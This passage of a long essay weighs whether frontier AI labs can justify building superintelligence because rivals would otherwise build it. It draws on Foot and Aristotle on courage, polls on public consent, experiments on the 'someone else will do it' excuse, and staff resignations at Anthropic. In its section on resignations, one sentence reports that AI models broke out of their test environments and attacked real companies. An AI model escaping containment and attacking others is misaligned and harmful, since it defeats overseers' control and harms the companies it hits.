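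Other writers tie courage more closely to justice. Cicero approved of the Stoics' definition of courage as the virtue that fights for what is right, and thought that boldness for selfish ends should be called something else. The blogger who argues with Foot goes further and calls the murderer a coward, because he gave in to greed when he should have obeyed his conscience. That stretches the word too far, since a greedy man may face a gun calmly. Voorhoeve attributes to Foot the more plausible view that courage requires "constancy in the pursuit of a good aim" by someone who knows the dangers.

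The opposing view is that courage, like strength and intelligence, can serve good or bad ends. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Susan Sontag wrote in *The New Yorker* that courage is morally neutral and that, whatever else one might say of the attackers, they were not cowards. A commenter on the 2009 post made a similar point about a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause. The commenter found something to admire in the Nazi's courage and self-discipline, and thought we would prefer him to be weak only because we want his cause to fail.

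This view fits the way soldiers speak of brave enemies. But Foot can explain that too, because the soldiers admire a trait that would be valuable in a better cause. She could also agree with Sontag that the attackers were not cowards and still decline to call their actions courageous.

Foot's example of a murderer does not fit AI developers, most of whom seem to want a good outcome. The claim that courage needs justice is more relevant to them, because people can wrong others while pursuing a good end. On the neutral view, a founder might be brave and still have no right to take the risk. Aristotle would not call such a founder fully courageous, because he thinks a brave person acts in the right way as well as for the right end. On either view, her boldness does not justify imposing the risk.

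### Who should decide

Carlsmith objects to any private company having the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger, and he supports efforts to prevent it. Better safety tests would not answer this objection, because it would apply even to a perfectly careful company. He adds in a footnote that ideally no single government or group of governments would have that power either, though he is less sure this is feasible if anyone is ever to build superintelligence.

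He is right to include governments. An elected government has authority over its own citizens that a company lacks, but American voters cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in Nigeria or Peru. A public project would meet the condition of authority better than a private one, but not fully.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more narrowly to Amodei's role in pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Karpf was responding to Amodei's September essay, which proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that the head of the company winning the race should not set the speed of the race.

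Karpf's best example is the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that the threat of large fines gives their findings weight. He expects evaluators in a lab either to earn far less than the staff they check, and so to apply for jobs there, or to depend on the same funders as the company. He fears a repeat of Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its fraud. Amodei had named METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

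Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. By Karpf's own account, Amodei's plan would make outside evaluation mandatory at all frontier labs, and in November Amodei outlined legislation. Companies can also give useful advice on rules, even though they should not write them. But for this check, Karpf is right to distinguish oversight a company permits from oversight it cannot refuse, like that of Eisenhower's superiors, who could dismiss him without his consent.

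### What polls show about consent

The public has never voted on whether to build superintelligence, so opinion polls are the closest thing we have to evidence of consent. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

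When Quinnipiac University asked people that month how concerned they were "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Asked to choose, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14% put innovation first (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026).

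The lack of trust matters more here than the fear. A frightened patient may still agree to an operation because she trusts the surgeon, but three-quarters of Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on AI, asked American adults who should determine how advanced AI develops. They ranked the companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. A lab would find it hard to use these results to argue that Americans have silently agreed to let it decide.

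The case for racing against other countries does not seem to persuade many voters. Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Eight in ten chose the careful approach, although they agreed much less about who should regulate AI.

Small changes in a question can change these figures a lot. Roser notes that when the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer between concern and excitement, 37% chose it. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, but only 30% chose to stop in a Quinnipiac poll that also offered slowing down. The polls were almost a year apart and differed in other ways, but the answer choices probably explain much of the gap. CBS News' *Will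 AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it.

None of these questions directly tests the "better us than them" argument. Someone may think AI is moving too fast and fear for human survival, but still want a careful lab at the frontier because she thinks a worse one would otherwise take its place. Being "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen is also a mild answer, and many lab employees would give a stronger one.

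Even a perfectly worded poll could not show consent, because a majority cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, just as a patient's neighbours cannot agree to an operation for him. Most of the people at risk live outside the United States. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults felt positive than negative about AI. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, notes more worry in Western countries. Someone who expects AI to improve her daily life has not thereby accepted a chance of extinction, though labs could cite her optimism as support. Young children and people not yet born cannot be asked at all.

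### Staying out exposes people too

The labs' best answer is that staying out would not give the public a choice. If rivals build dangerous AI, people face a risk they never accepted, and a careful lab that could have reduced that risk by taking part has left them to face it. If people had to choose between that risk and a smaller one, they would presumably pick the smaller.

This answer corrects the impression that the lab is endangering people who would otherwise be safe, but it covers only the size of the risk, not who creates it. In the invented example, a new lab cut the overall risk from 18% to 16.9%, but its own system accounted for 3.6 percentage points of the remaining risk. If that system caused the catastrophe, the lab would have killed people rather than merely failed to save them.

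Foot gave this difference a lot of weight. She introduced the trolley problem, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* explains, contrasts saving five people by turning a threat towards one person with saving them by deliberately harming one. In another of her cases, a rescuer can reach five people only by driving over someone trapped on the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* takes her view of this case to show that we may not kill one person to save five. A lab that only published safety methods for its rivals to use would be like someone who slows the trolley. A lab that builds its own frontier system is more like someone who sends a second trolley with better brakes down the same track, hoping to get ahead of the first.

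The labs can reasonably reply that if a lab really lowers the total risk of extinction, it sacrifices nobody, whereas in the cases Foot forbids, one person dies so that others can live. If a runaway bus were about to crash and there were no time to talk, a passenger could seize the wheel without a vote, and we would call her brave if she had good reason to think she could steer.

But the labs have had time to talk to the public. OpenAI has existed since 2015 and Anthropic since 2021, so the public is like a patient who is awake. A surgeon cannot overrule that patient by saying he would agree if he understood the odds, especially when her estimate of the odds is uncertain and she will earn a fortune from the operation. The risk from rivals gives a lab a reason to ask for permission to build, perhaps urgently, but the lab still has to ask.

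No lab could get the agreement of eight billion people, and we don't ask that of airlines or power stations either. Instead, public bodies that can refuse them permission decide on everyone's behalf, however imperfectly. A frontier AI lab can fairly reply that no government issues a licence for its work, and that its rivals would keep building while it waited for one. But it should still press governments to create a licence, publish its own estimate of the danger in terms a layperson can follow, and agree in advance to stop if it is refused one.

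## Fourth check: is the motive conviction or rationalization?

A lab that publishes its own estimate of the danger is asking outsiders to trust people who draw salaries from the lab, usually own part of it, and have spent years explaining to their friends why they work there. Those people may still be right, but an outsider who can't redo their calculations has to ask whether they wanted their conclusion before they looked at the evidence.

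People rationalize when they make a choice because of one motive and defend it with reasons that did not influence them. They usually believe the reasons they give.

### How a sincere person rationalizes

The psychologist Ziva Kunda explained how this happens in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of decades of experiments. People sometimes reason to find the right answer, whatever it is, and sometimes to reach a particular answer they want. Even then they can't believe just anything, because they want to think of themselves as reasonable, so they look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts that support the answer they want, and they examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. It feels like ordinary thinking, and they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts.

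In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such difference.

Motivated reasoning is easiest where the evidence is thin. A founder can't easily persuade herself that a failing product is selling well, but nobody can measure how much her lab speeds up its rivals. In the invented example under the first check, the verdict on joining reversed when the lab added about 2.6 percentage points to its rivals' risk. A founder who wants to build only has to estimate 2.5 points instead of 3. Nobody could show that she chose the estimate to justify building, and she might not realize it herself. Being clever is little protection, since clever people are good at constructing arguments.

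Critics can reason this way too. Someone who has resigned from a lab or built a career on warning about AI also has an answer she would like to be true.

### The mouse experiments

Economists have studied what people do when they can tell themselves that the harm will happen anyway. This research began with *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46%) took the money.

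Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes how other participants traded. A seller had charge of a mouse and could bargain with a buyer over how to divide €20. If they agreed, both got money and the mouse died. In this version, 26 of the 36 sellers (72%) accepted €10 or less. In a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was 76%. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some, though participants learned this only afterwards. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

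Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a flaw in the comparison. The people who decided alone chose once, while the traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price he or she accepted in any round. Bartling and colleagues ran a new experiment that varied trading and repetition separately. Participants could take money for themselves or let the experimenters give 60 Swiss francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. These are the shares willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

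| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41% | 69% |
| Trading in a market | 42% | 75% |

Repetition raised the figures substantially, while trading barely changed them. Part of the rise comes from judging people by their worst round. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, both ten-round figures fell to about 57%, still well above the one-round figures. The 2013 study is therefore poor evidence that markets corrupt people.

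The new finding may matter more for AI companies than the old one. Without a market, about 60% of the people who played ten rounds changed their price at least once. In their most moral round, these people behaved no worse than the people who chose only once. They kept their standard in some rounds and dropped it in others, perhaps because behaving well once made them feel entitled to relax later. A lab that releases several models a year faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, so one careful release is weak evidence that the others are careful too.

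### Testing "someone else will do it"

A later experiment comes closer to the developers' argument. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, put 128 people into groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others chose. If anyone took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% took it, compared with 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone about a single mouse. At least one person in every group took the money, so all the groups' mice died. People who thought their own refusal was unlikely to matter were much more likely to take the money.

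Everyone in this comparison chose only once, so the objection about repetition does not apply. But the people who decided alone match those in the 2013 study in number and result. They appear to be the same group, and if they are, the two mouse studies are not independent. The difference is also barely statistically significant.

A second experiment by Falk and colleagues strengthens the result. They replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3% of 120 people in groups where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation. When the groups learned what had happened and chose again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone twice.

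In another version, people chose in turn and could see what those before them had done. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, nearly everyone who followed took the money. Among those who had to choose first, 43% took the money in the first round and 77% in the second, by which time most had seen the donation lost. In the AI industry, too, one participant is enough to cause the harm, and each can see that others have already gone ahead.

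The results don't show that all this is rationalization. In the charity experiment, participants greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would be decisive, but people who took no part in the decision overestimated it about as much. So self-serving beliefs about the facts were probably not the main cause. Many people seem to have accepted the argument, and they were right that their own refusal would have saved nothing. As under the second check, people can each reason correctly and still produce a result that most of them would reject.

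Other experiments give better evidence that people want an excuse. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, mentions a 2016 study by Falk and Szech in which almost a third of participants paid to make it less clear that a morally questionable outcome depended on them. Participants who already had a reason to accept that outcome would not have needed to pay for this.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, surveyed 2,414 Germans about everyday purchases, such as a cheap flight from Munich to Paris or a more expensive train with lower emissions. A fifth of the participants had one of their choices carried out, as a payment to themselves or a donation to cut emissions. Some participants read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In the preliminary results, such reminders led to more selfish choices, especially for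 travel and clothing, and made people see those choices as less morally wrong. Anyone can work out that an airline may sell the seat to someone else, so the reminder probably works by making people feel permitted to choose selfishly, not by informing them.

### Whether a clear norm helps

If people use the excuse mainly when they are unsure whether an act is wrong, a clear social norm might stop them. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested this in a series of experiments. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, their 2017 working paper, reported that people did not use the "replacement excuse" where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place. In the published version (2023), Bartling and Özdemir more cautiously describe the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear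 norm "can limit" the excuse.

Ziegler and colleagues found the opposite in a market where every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, 16% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and still cancelled the full donation. When each could trade up to three, 32% did. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that anyone who held back was fully replaceable, 83% did. Traders in all three markets judged the trading about equally inappropriate, so those who traded did so despite knowing the norm. Traders who learned that many people had been active in an earlier session also traded more, which suggests that believing they were replaceable was itself a cause.

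So a norm may weaken the excuse, but agreeing that something is wrong is not enough to restrain people who think others will do it. With frontier AI there is hardly any agreement, since building it is legal, investors reward it, and respected people disagree about whether it is admirable or indefensible. According to the more hopeful of the two findings, the excuse works best when there is no clear norm.

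Someone who sincerely believes she is replaceable should favour a rule that binds everybody, because it would stop her replacement too. But in an experiment by Holzmann (2026), making consumers replaceable lowered their support for a carbon price by five percentage points when the revenue went into the general state budget, though not when it was used in other ways. This result is small, conditional and about a different subject, but it gives a reason to check whether labs that justify their work by pointing to rivals also work for rules that would bind those rivals.

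### How far this reaches a company

Most participants in the Bonn experiments were students who had a few minutes to decide about €10, and in the mouse experiments not even the researchers handing over the money knew what each person had earned. The leaders of an AI company deliberate for years, publish their reasons and will take the blame if things go badly. This may make them more careful, or it may give them time to build a better rationalization, and the experiments don't show which.

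The developers also claim more than the excuse does. A participant who takes the €10 thinks the outcome will be the same whatever she does, whereas a safety-minded lab thinks its involvement will make the outcome better. Falk and colleagues give the example of Boris Johnson, who as Britain's foreign secretary in 2016 answered a proposal to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would fill the gap with "nothing like the same compunctions". They call this reasoning, which is nearly identical to "better us than them", a refined version of the replacement argument, and suspect that such versions are often mere excuses.

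Johnson's claim could have been true, but to support it, he would have had to show which sales Britain's compunctions had stopped. Labs can meet that test more easily, because they can point to safety methods they have published and models they have held back.

Falk and colleagues also quote Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping hide the company's losses. Fastow said, probably correctly on both points, that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it".

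This evidence shows that ordinary people need very little money to act on the thought that others will do the harm anyway, and that they act on it more readily once they have seen others do the harm. It doesn't show that any particular founder is rationalizing, but a founder who finds the thought persuasive should remember that most people would, including those with much worse reasons for building.

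### The money at stake

The sums at Anthropic are much larger than €10. When Carlsmith announced in 2025 that he was joining the company, one reader of his post said it offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Carlsmith noted that a large part of such pay is in shares, so employees lose money if the company does badly.

Personal pay is only part of the pressure. A leader with no interest in wealth would still have to think about customers, staff and bills when deciding whether to delay a model. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would, despite "all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary".

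Labs can fairly reply that if a careful lab has to be at the frontier, it has to make money. Frontier models cost so much that only a company with large revenues can build them, and researchers who could earn fortunes elsewhere may not come for a modest salary. This explains why the financial incentive exists, but the incentive is still just as strong.

### Carlsmith's precautions

Carlsmith also described how he would guard against his own bias. He had published his main views on AI before he took the job, so readers can see whether they drift. He planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if his Anthropic shares lost their value. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but it agreed beforehand that he could otherwise write freely in his own name. He said that losing this freedom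 would be a strong reason to leave. If he came to think that joining had been a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

A reader asked Carlsmith why someone who would help shape Claude's values should own shares, and so stand to lose a large sum if he concluded that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and applied most to the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. But he also wanted money to give away, and he gave weight to freedom, security, his family and perhaps having children. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep the question open. He added that giving them up would not remove every bias, because an employee may also stay quiet to protect a salary.

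Carlsmith is unusually candid about his bias, which helps other people allow for it but doesn't remove it. He will still be the judge of whether his views have drifted for good reasons, and he declined to promise that they would not move closer to his colleagues'. Declining that promise seems right, because he might learn something, but a person whose views were drifting for bad reasons would also decline to make it.

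An Anthropic colleague who also holds shares said he had never noticed them affecting his decisions when he argued for something that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, which is correct on Kunda's account. The colleague agreed that outsiders don't have to believe him.

Giving shares to charity weakens the financial motive less than it seems to. One employee reported a legally binding pledge to give away half of his shares. By his account, the company adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees give, up to half of their holdings. Such a pledge greatly reduces the private gain, but a donor who cares about the charity still wants the shares to rise, and the match turns every extra dollar donated into four. There is also an argument for keeping shares, because a shareholder who urges colleagues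 to slow down can point out that she will lose money too.

Carlsmith warns against a bad version of the developers' argument, in which someone builds because she wants to be "part of the action". Both the good and bad versions include the same claim about other people, which removes an objection to building but doesn't give anyone a reason to build. In the good version, she builds to make the outcome safer rather than for the excitement. Someone unsure which version is hers can ask whether she would leave if her work turned out to be exciting but useless for safety.

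### Five states that look like courage

The colleague with shares thought that other things biased him more than money did. He listed the people around him, a secure and prestigious job, not wanting to hurt anyone's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. Some of these resemble states that Aristotle describes in book III, chapter 8 of the *Ethics*. He lists five that people mistake for courage because those in them also stand firm in danger.

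**Fear of disgrace.** Citizen soldiers hold their ground because their city honours the brave and shames cowards. Aristotle thinks this motive comes closest to real courage, since honour is a noble thing to want. One of his examples is Hector, who in Homer's *Iliad* stays outside the walls of Troy to face Achilles because he dreads the reproach of Polydamas, whose advice to retreat he had rejected the night before. A lab's leaders are in a similar position once they have told the world why they must build, because stopping would prove their critics right. An observer can look for times when leaders dropped a position they had defended in public. Amodei's change of mind about the pace of AI counts in his favour here, though he has not reversed the decision to build. Anthropic's race to the top also relies on fear of disgrace, because it makes carelessness embarrassing for rivals, and this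 may work very well even on companies that lack courage.

**Professional experience.** Hired soldiers seem brave because they know which alarms are false and how to use their weapons. Aristotle says they are the first to run when the danger is too great for them, while citizen soldiers die at their posts. A lab's counterparts are engineers who have tested one model after another and seen many frightening predictions fail. Their real skill is part of what a safety-minded lab has to offer. The warning sign is confidence that goes beyond their experience. If all the evidence that a method works comes from models too weak to defeat it, the engineers know little about how it would work on a model that could.

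**Anger.** Aristotle says that men who fight from anger or for revenge are fierce but not brave, like wounded animals that charge at the people who hurt them. He allows that anger helps brave people who already have the right aim. In a lab, anger takes the form of rivalry with a former employer, another founder or a foreign government. An observer can check whether the lab's plans respond to what the rival does. If the rival becomes more careful and the lab just finds a new reason to beat it, the danger was probably never the lab's main concern.

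**Hopefulness from past success.** Aristotle says that people who are confident because they have often won are like drunks, who are also full of hope, and that they run when things go badly. AI companies have had many such victories. Their founders bet correctly that larger models would keep improving when many experts doubted it. But their being right about how capable AI would become is little evidence that they are right about whether anyone can control it. A sign of this kind of confidence is that a leader answers questions about safety by citing commercial or technical success, or can't name a result that would make her less confident. Aristotle also thinks that staying calm in a sudden danger shows more courage than staying calm in one we foresaw, because there is no time to calculate. How a lab acts in the first hours after an unexpected failure may therefore be better evidence of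 its motives than a policy that took months to write.

**Ignorance of the danger.** Aristotle's example is a force from Argos that attacked some Spartans after mistaking them for weaker troops, and fled on learning who they were. The leading labs' founders are hard to accuse of ignorance, because they have described the danger at length. The charge does fit some investors, and staff who joined for the pay or the technical interest and have never studied the case that AI could be catastrophic. A lab can also find it convenient to stay ignorant. The sign of this is that it hasn't run a test it could run, particularly when a bad result would require it to delay a release.

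Most people have more than one motive. An engineer may be ashamed to leave, angry at a rival and rightly convinced that her work makes the world safer. In Aristotle's view, she is brave if that conviction alone would keep her there. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, so they learn more from moments when the motives conflict, as when restraint costs money (see the sixth check).

### What a suspect motive does and doesn't prove

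Even if a critic shows that a founder wanted wealth and fame and adopted the "better us than them" argument afterwards, the argument could still be sound. To answer it, the critic also has to address whether others would have built the system and whether the founder's lab lowers the risk, which depend on facts that her motives don't change.

But almost nobody can check those facts directly. The public relies on the labs for much of what it knows about how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work, so the labs' motives matter a great deal.

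Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to lower or raise the total risk. If an impartial assessor who gets such questions right 80% of the time tells her that the lab lowers the risk, she should become 80% confident that it does. Now suppose that the lab assesses itself instead, and that it would report lowering the risk 95% of the time when this is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The same favourable report should now raise her confidence only from 50% to about 54%. The lab may be completely sincere, but its report is weak evidence because it would probably have said the same thing either way.

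If the lab reported instead that it was raising the risk, the outsider should be 80% confident that this was true, just as if the impartial assessor had said so. A speaker's bias doesn't weaken statements that go against their own interest. Carlsmith may be right both that no developer, including his own employer, has an adequate plan for superintelligence and that Anthropic does more good than harm, but the first view deserves more weight because he had less reason to want it to be true.

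This kind of bias is also a reason to want assessors whose income doesn't depend on the answer, apart from Karpf's question of who has the right to decide.

### Leaning the other way

At the end of book II, Aristotle advises us to find out which errors we are drawn to by noticing what gives us pleasure and pain. We should then pull ourselves towards the opposite extreme, as people do when they straighten a bent stick. He warns us to guard most against pleasure, because we do not judge it impartially.

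People at a frontier lab have many reasons to enjoy building. The work is fascinating and well paid, their friends do it, and it puts them at the centre of events. They should therefore demand stronger evidence for going ahead than for holding back. Someone who most enjoys feeling blameless should take the case for joining more seriously than she would like to. Both adjustments correct for a known bias and should go no further than that bias requires.

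A lab could show that it is correcting for its bias by answering questions like these in public:

- What did you predict, before your last few models, about their dangers and about how rivals would respond, and what happened?
- If you take the least favourable figure that you consider plausible for how much you speed up the race, do you still lower the total risk?
- How much money would each person who can block a release lose by blocking it?
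- Whom have you asked to make the best case that the company should stop, and will you publish what they wrote?
- Would you accept your own argument, with the names changed, from the rival you trust least?

A lab can produce polished answers to any of these questions. The one about predictions is the hardest to answer dishonestly, if the lab published its predictions before it knew the results.

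## Fifth check: what else could a brave developer do?

Developers usually describe their choice as either building at the frontier or leaving AI to people who care less about the danger. Described that way, building nearly always wins. Aristotle thinks a wise person considers the options more carefully before choosing. In book III, chapter 3 of the *Ethics*, he writes that people who deliberate take their end as given and look for means to it. If several means would work, they ask which would reach it "most easily and best".

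Someone who wants AI development to go safely has at least seven other options. She can refuse to join a lab. If she already works at one, she can resign and speak out, or stay and work on safety. A company can build only models that are behind the frontier, campaign for a legal limit that applies to everyone, promise to stop if certain rivals do, or stop alone.

A choice between joining the race and staying out can omit a safer option. In the first check's invented example, the risk of catastrophe was 18% if the lab stayed out and 18.3% if it joined. Suppose instead that the lab builds only models about as strong as those its rivals released a year earlier. It never builds the dangerous system first, and its presence doesn't make that system more likely to arrive. It adds half a percentage point to its rivals' risk by speeding up the race and removes one and a half points through its influence.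 The risk is then 0.9 × (0.20 + 0.005 − 0.015), or 17.1%, lower than under either original option. But if nobody listens to a lab that is a year behind, its influence is zero and the risk is 18.45%, higher than under either.

### Refusing to join

A founder who refuses to build frontier AI gives up a possible fortune and a say in what happens. The effect of her refusal depends on how replaceable she is and on what she does instead. A reader of Carlsmith's post complained that he had ignored an obvious alternative to joining Anthropic, which was to work for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public advocate.

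Carlsmith had partly answered this. He agrees that holding back AI development is extremely important, but thinks somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, since many delays are meant to give people time to do that. He adds that people inside a lab can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. He concedes that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety. If so, the next talented recruit might do more good by refusing the job and working in a government or a nonprofit.

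### Resigning and speaking out

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he made a different complaint about each of his employers. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly.

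paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes Coxon's suggestion that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions". He then left the industry.

The replies from people still at Anthropic were more surprising than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment, publicly agreed with Coxon. He thought the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three men. According to paddo,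 Amodei told CNN within a week that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February had reached about 1 million. Paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues. That is plausible, because readers can dismiss one departing employee more easily than several who have stayed. But the public was also already paying attention, because AI models had broken out of their test environments that summer and attacked real companies.

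Neither company stopped building. Fortune's reporter complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. This is only partly fair to Coxon, who had named a possible remedy and asked something specific of his fellow researchers.

How brave was he? He gave up his Anthropic shares after only four months there, though he told Axios that he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He told the public what his colleagues believed, which turned out to be accurate, and predicted where the pressure would lead, but he did not expose any misconduct.

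The verdict also depends on Coxon's job. He was a pretraining researcher, and his work made models more powerful, so by leaving he withdrew a small contribution to the danger he was warning about. A safety researcher who leaves also withdraws work that might reduce that danger.

Sharma, who had worked on safeguards, gave a more personal reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and Gizmodo reports that he wanted work that would let him keep his integrity. That is an honourable reason to change jobs, but outsiders can learn little from it about what Anthropic had done. People may also leave because the facts have changed, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he quit the atomic bomb project.

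### Staying to do safety work

Marks explained that he had stayed to work on safety because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. He thinks developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He also thinks their methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. If there is a plan, he wrote, it is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to train their successors better than people can train today's models.

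The Next Web contrasts Coxon, who decided the reasoning about rivals was not good enough to justify staying, with Hubinger, who decided it was. Both may have chosen correctly, because their jobs were so different. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. It is certainly strange to put the chance of human extinction above 10% and then go back to work at a company that might cause it, but a doctor who thinks her hospital is dangerous may still have good reason to keep treating its patients.

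The comparison is imperfect because safety research can also make a lab's products easier to sell. Respected researchers also improve the company's reputation by working there. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would signal more approval of it than he felt, and he published his criticisms partly to prevent that. He is also wary of any case for working there that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing even when that would cripple it commercially. An employee who stays to influence such a decision should ask whether anyone would listen to her when it came.

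### Building behind the frontier

A lab that deliberately stays behind loses customers, and probably some of the recruits who want to work on the best models. If it were a year behind, it could still study most of the safety problems that Anthropic expects to show up only in powerful models, but it would seldom discover them before the public was exposed to them.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a stricter rule in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that a lab that has the best model and says AI should slow down should make sure its own organisation can't use that model. The lab would then neither advance the frontier nor gain power over everyone else. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, by using its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried.

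Howard doesn't want AI to slow down, so he may enjoy catching Anthropic in an inconsistency. His proposal would also keep the frontier from advancing only if no rival were close behind. Even so, it separates having a powerful model to study from using it to build the next one, which labs tend to conflate. A company could do only the first and still keep much of what it says it needs the frontier for.

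It matters how far a lab is behind the leader. A lab three months behind may put almost as much pressure on the leader to move faster as an equal would. If the lab is three years behind, the leader may not be interested in anything it says. And a company that tried to lead and failed can't claim that it is behind out of restraint.

### Campaigning for a common legal limit

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. They added that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately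 pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" and that they wanted only the option to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

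The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith. A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed by that evening. The total later passed 1,300.

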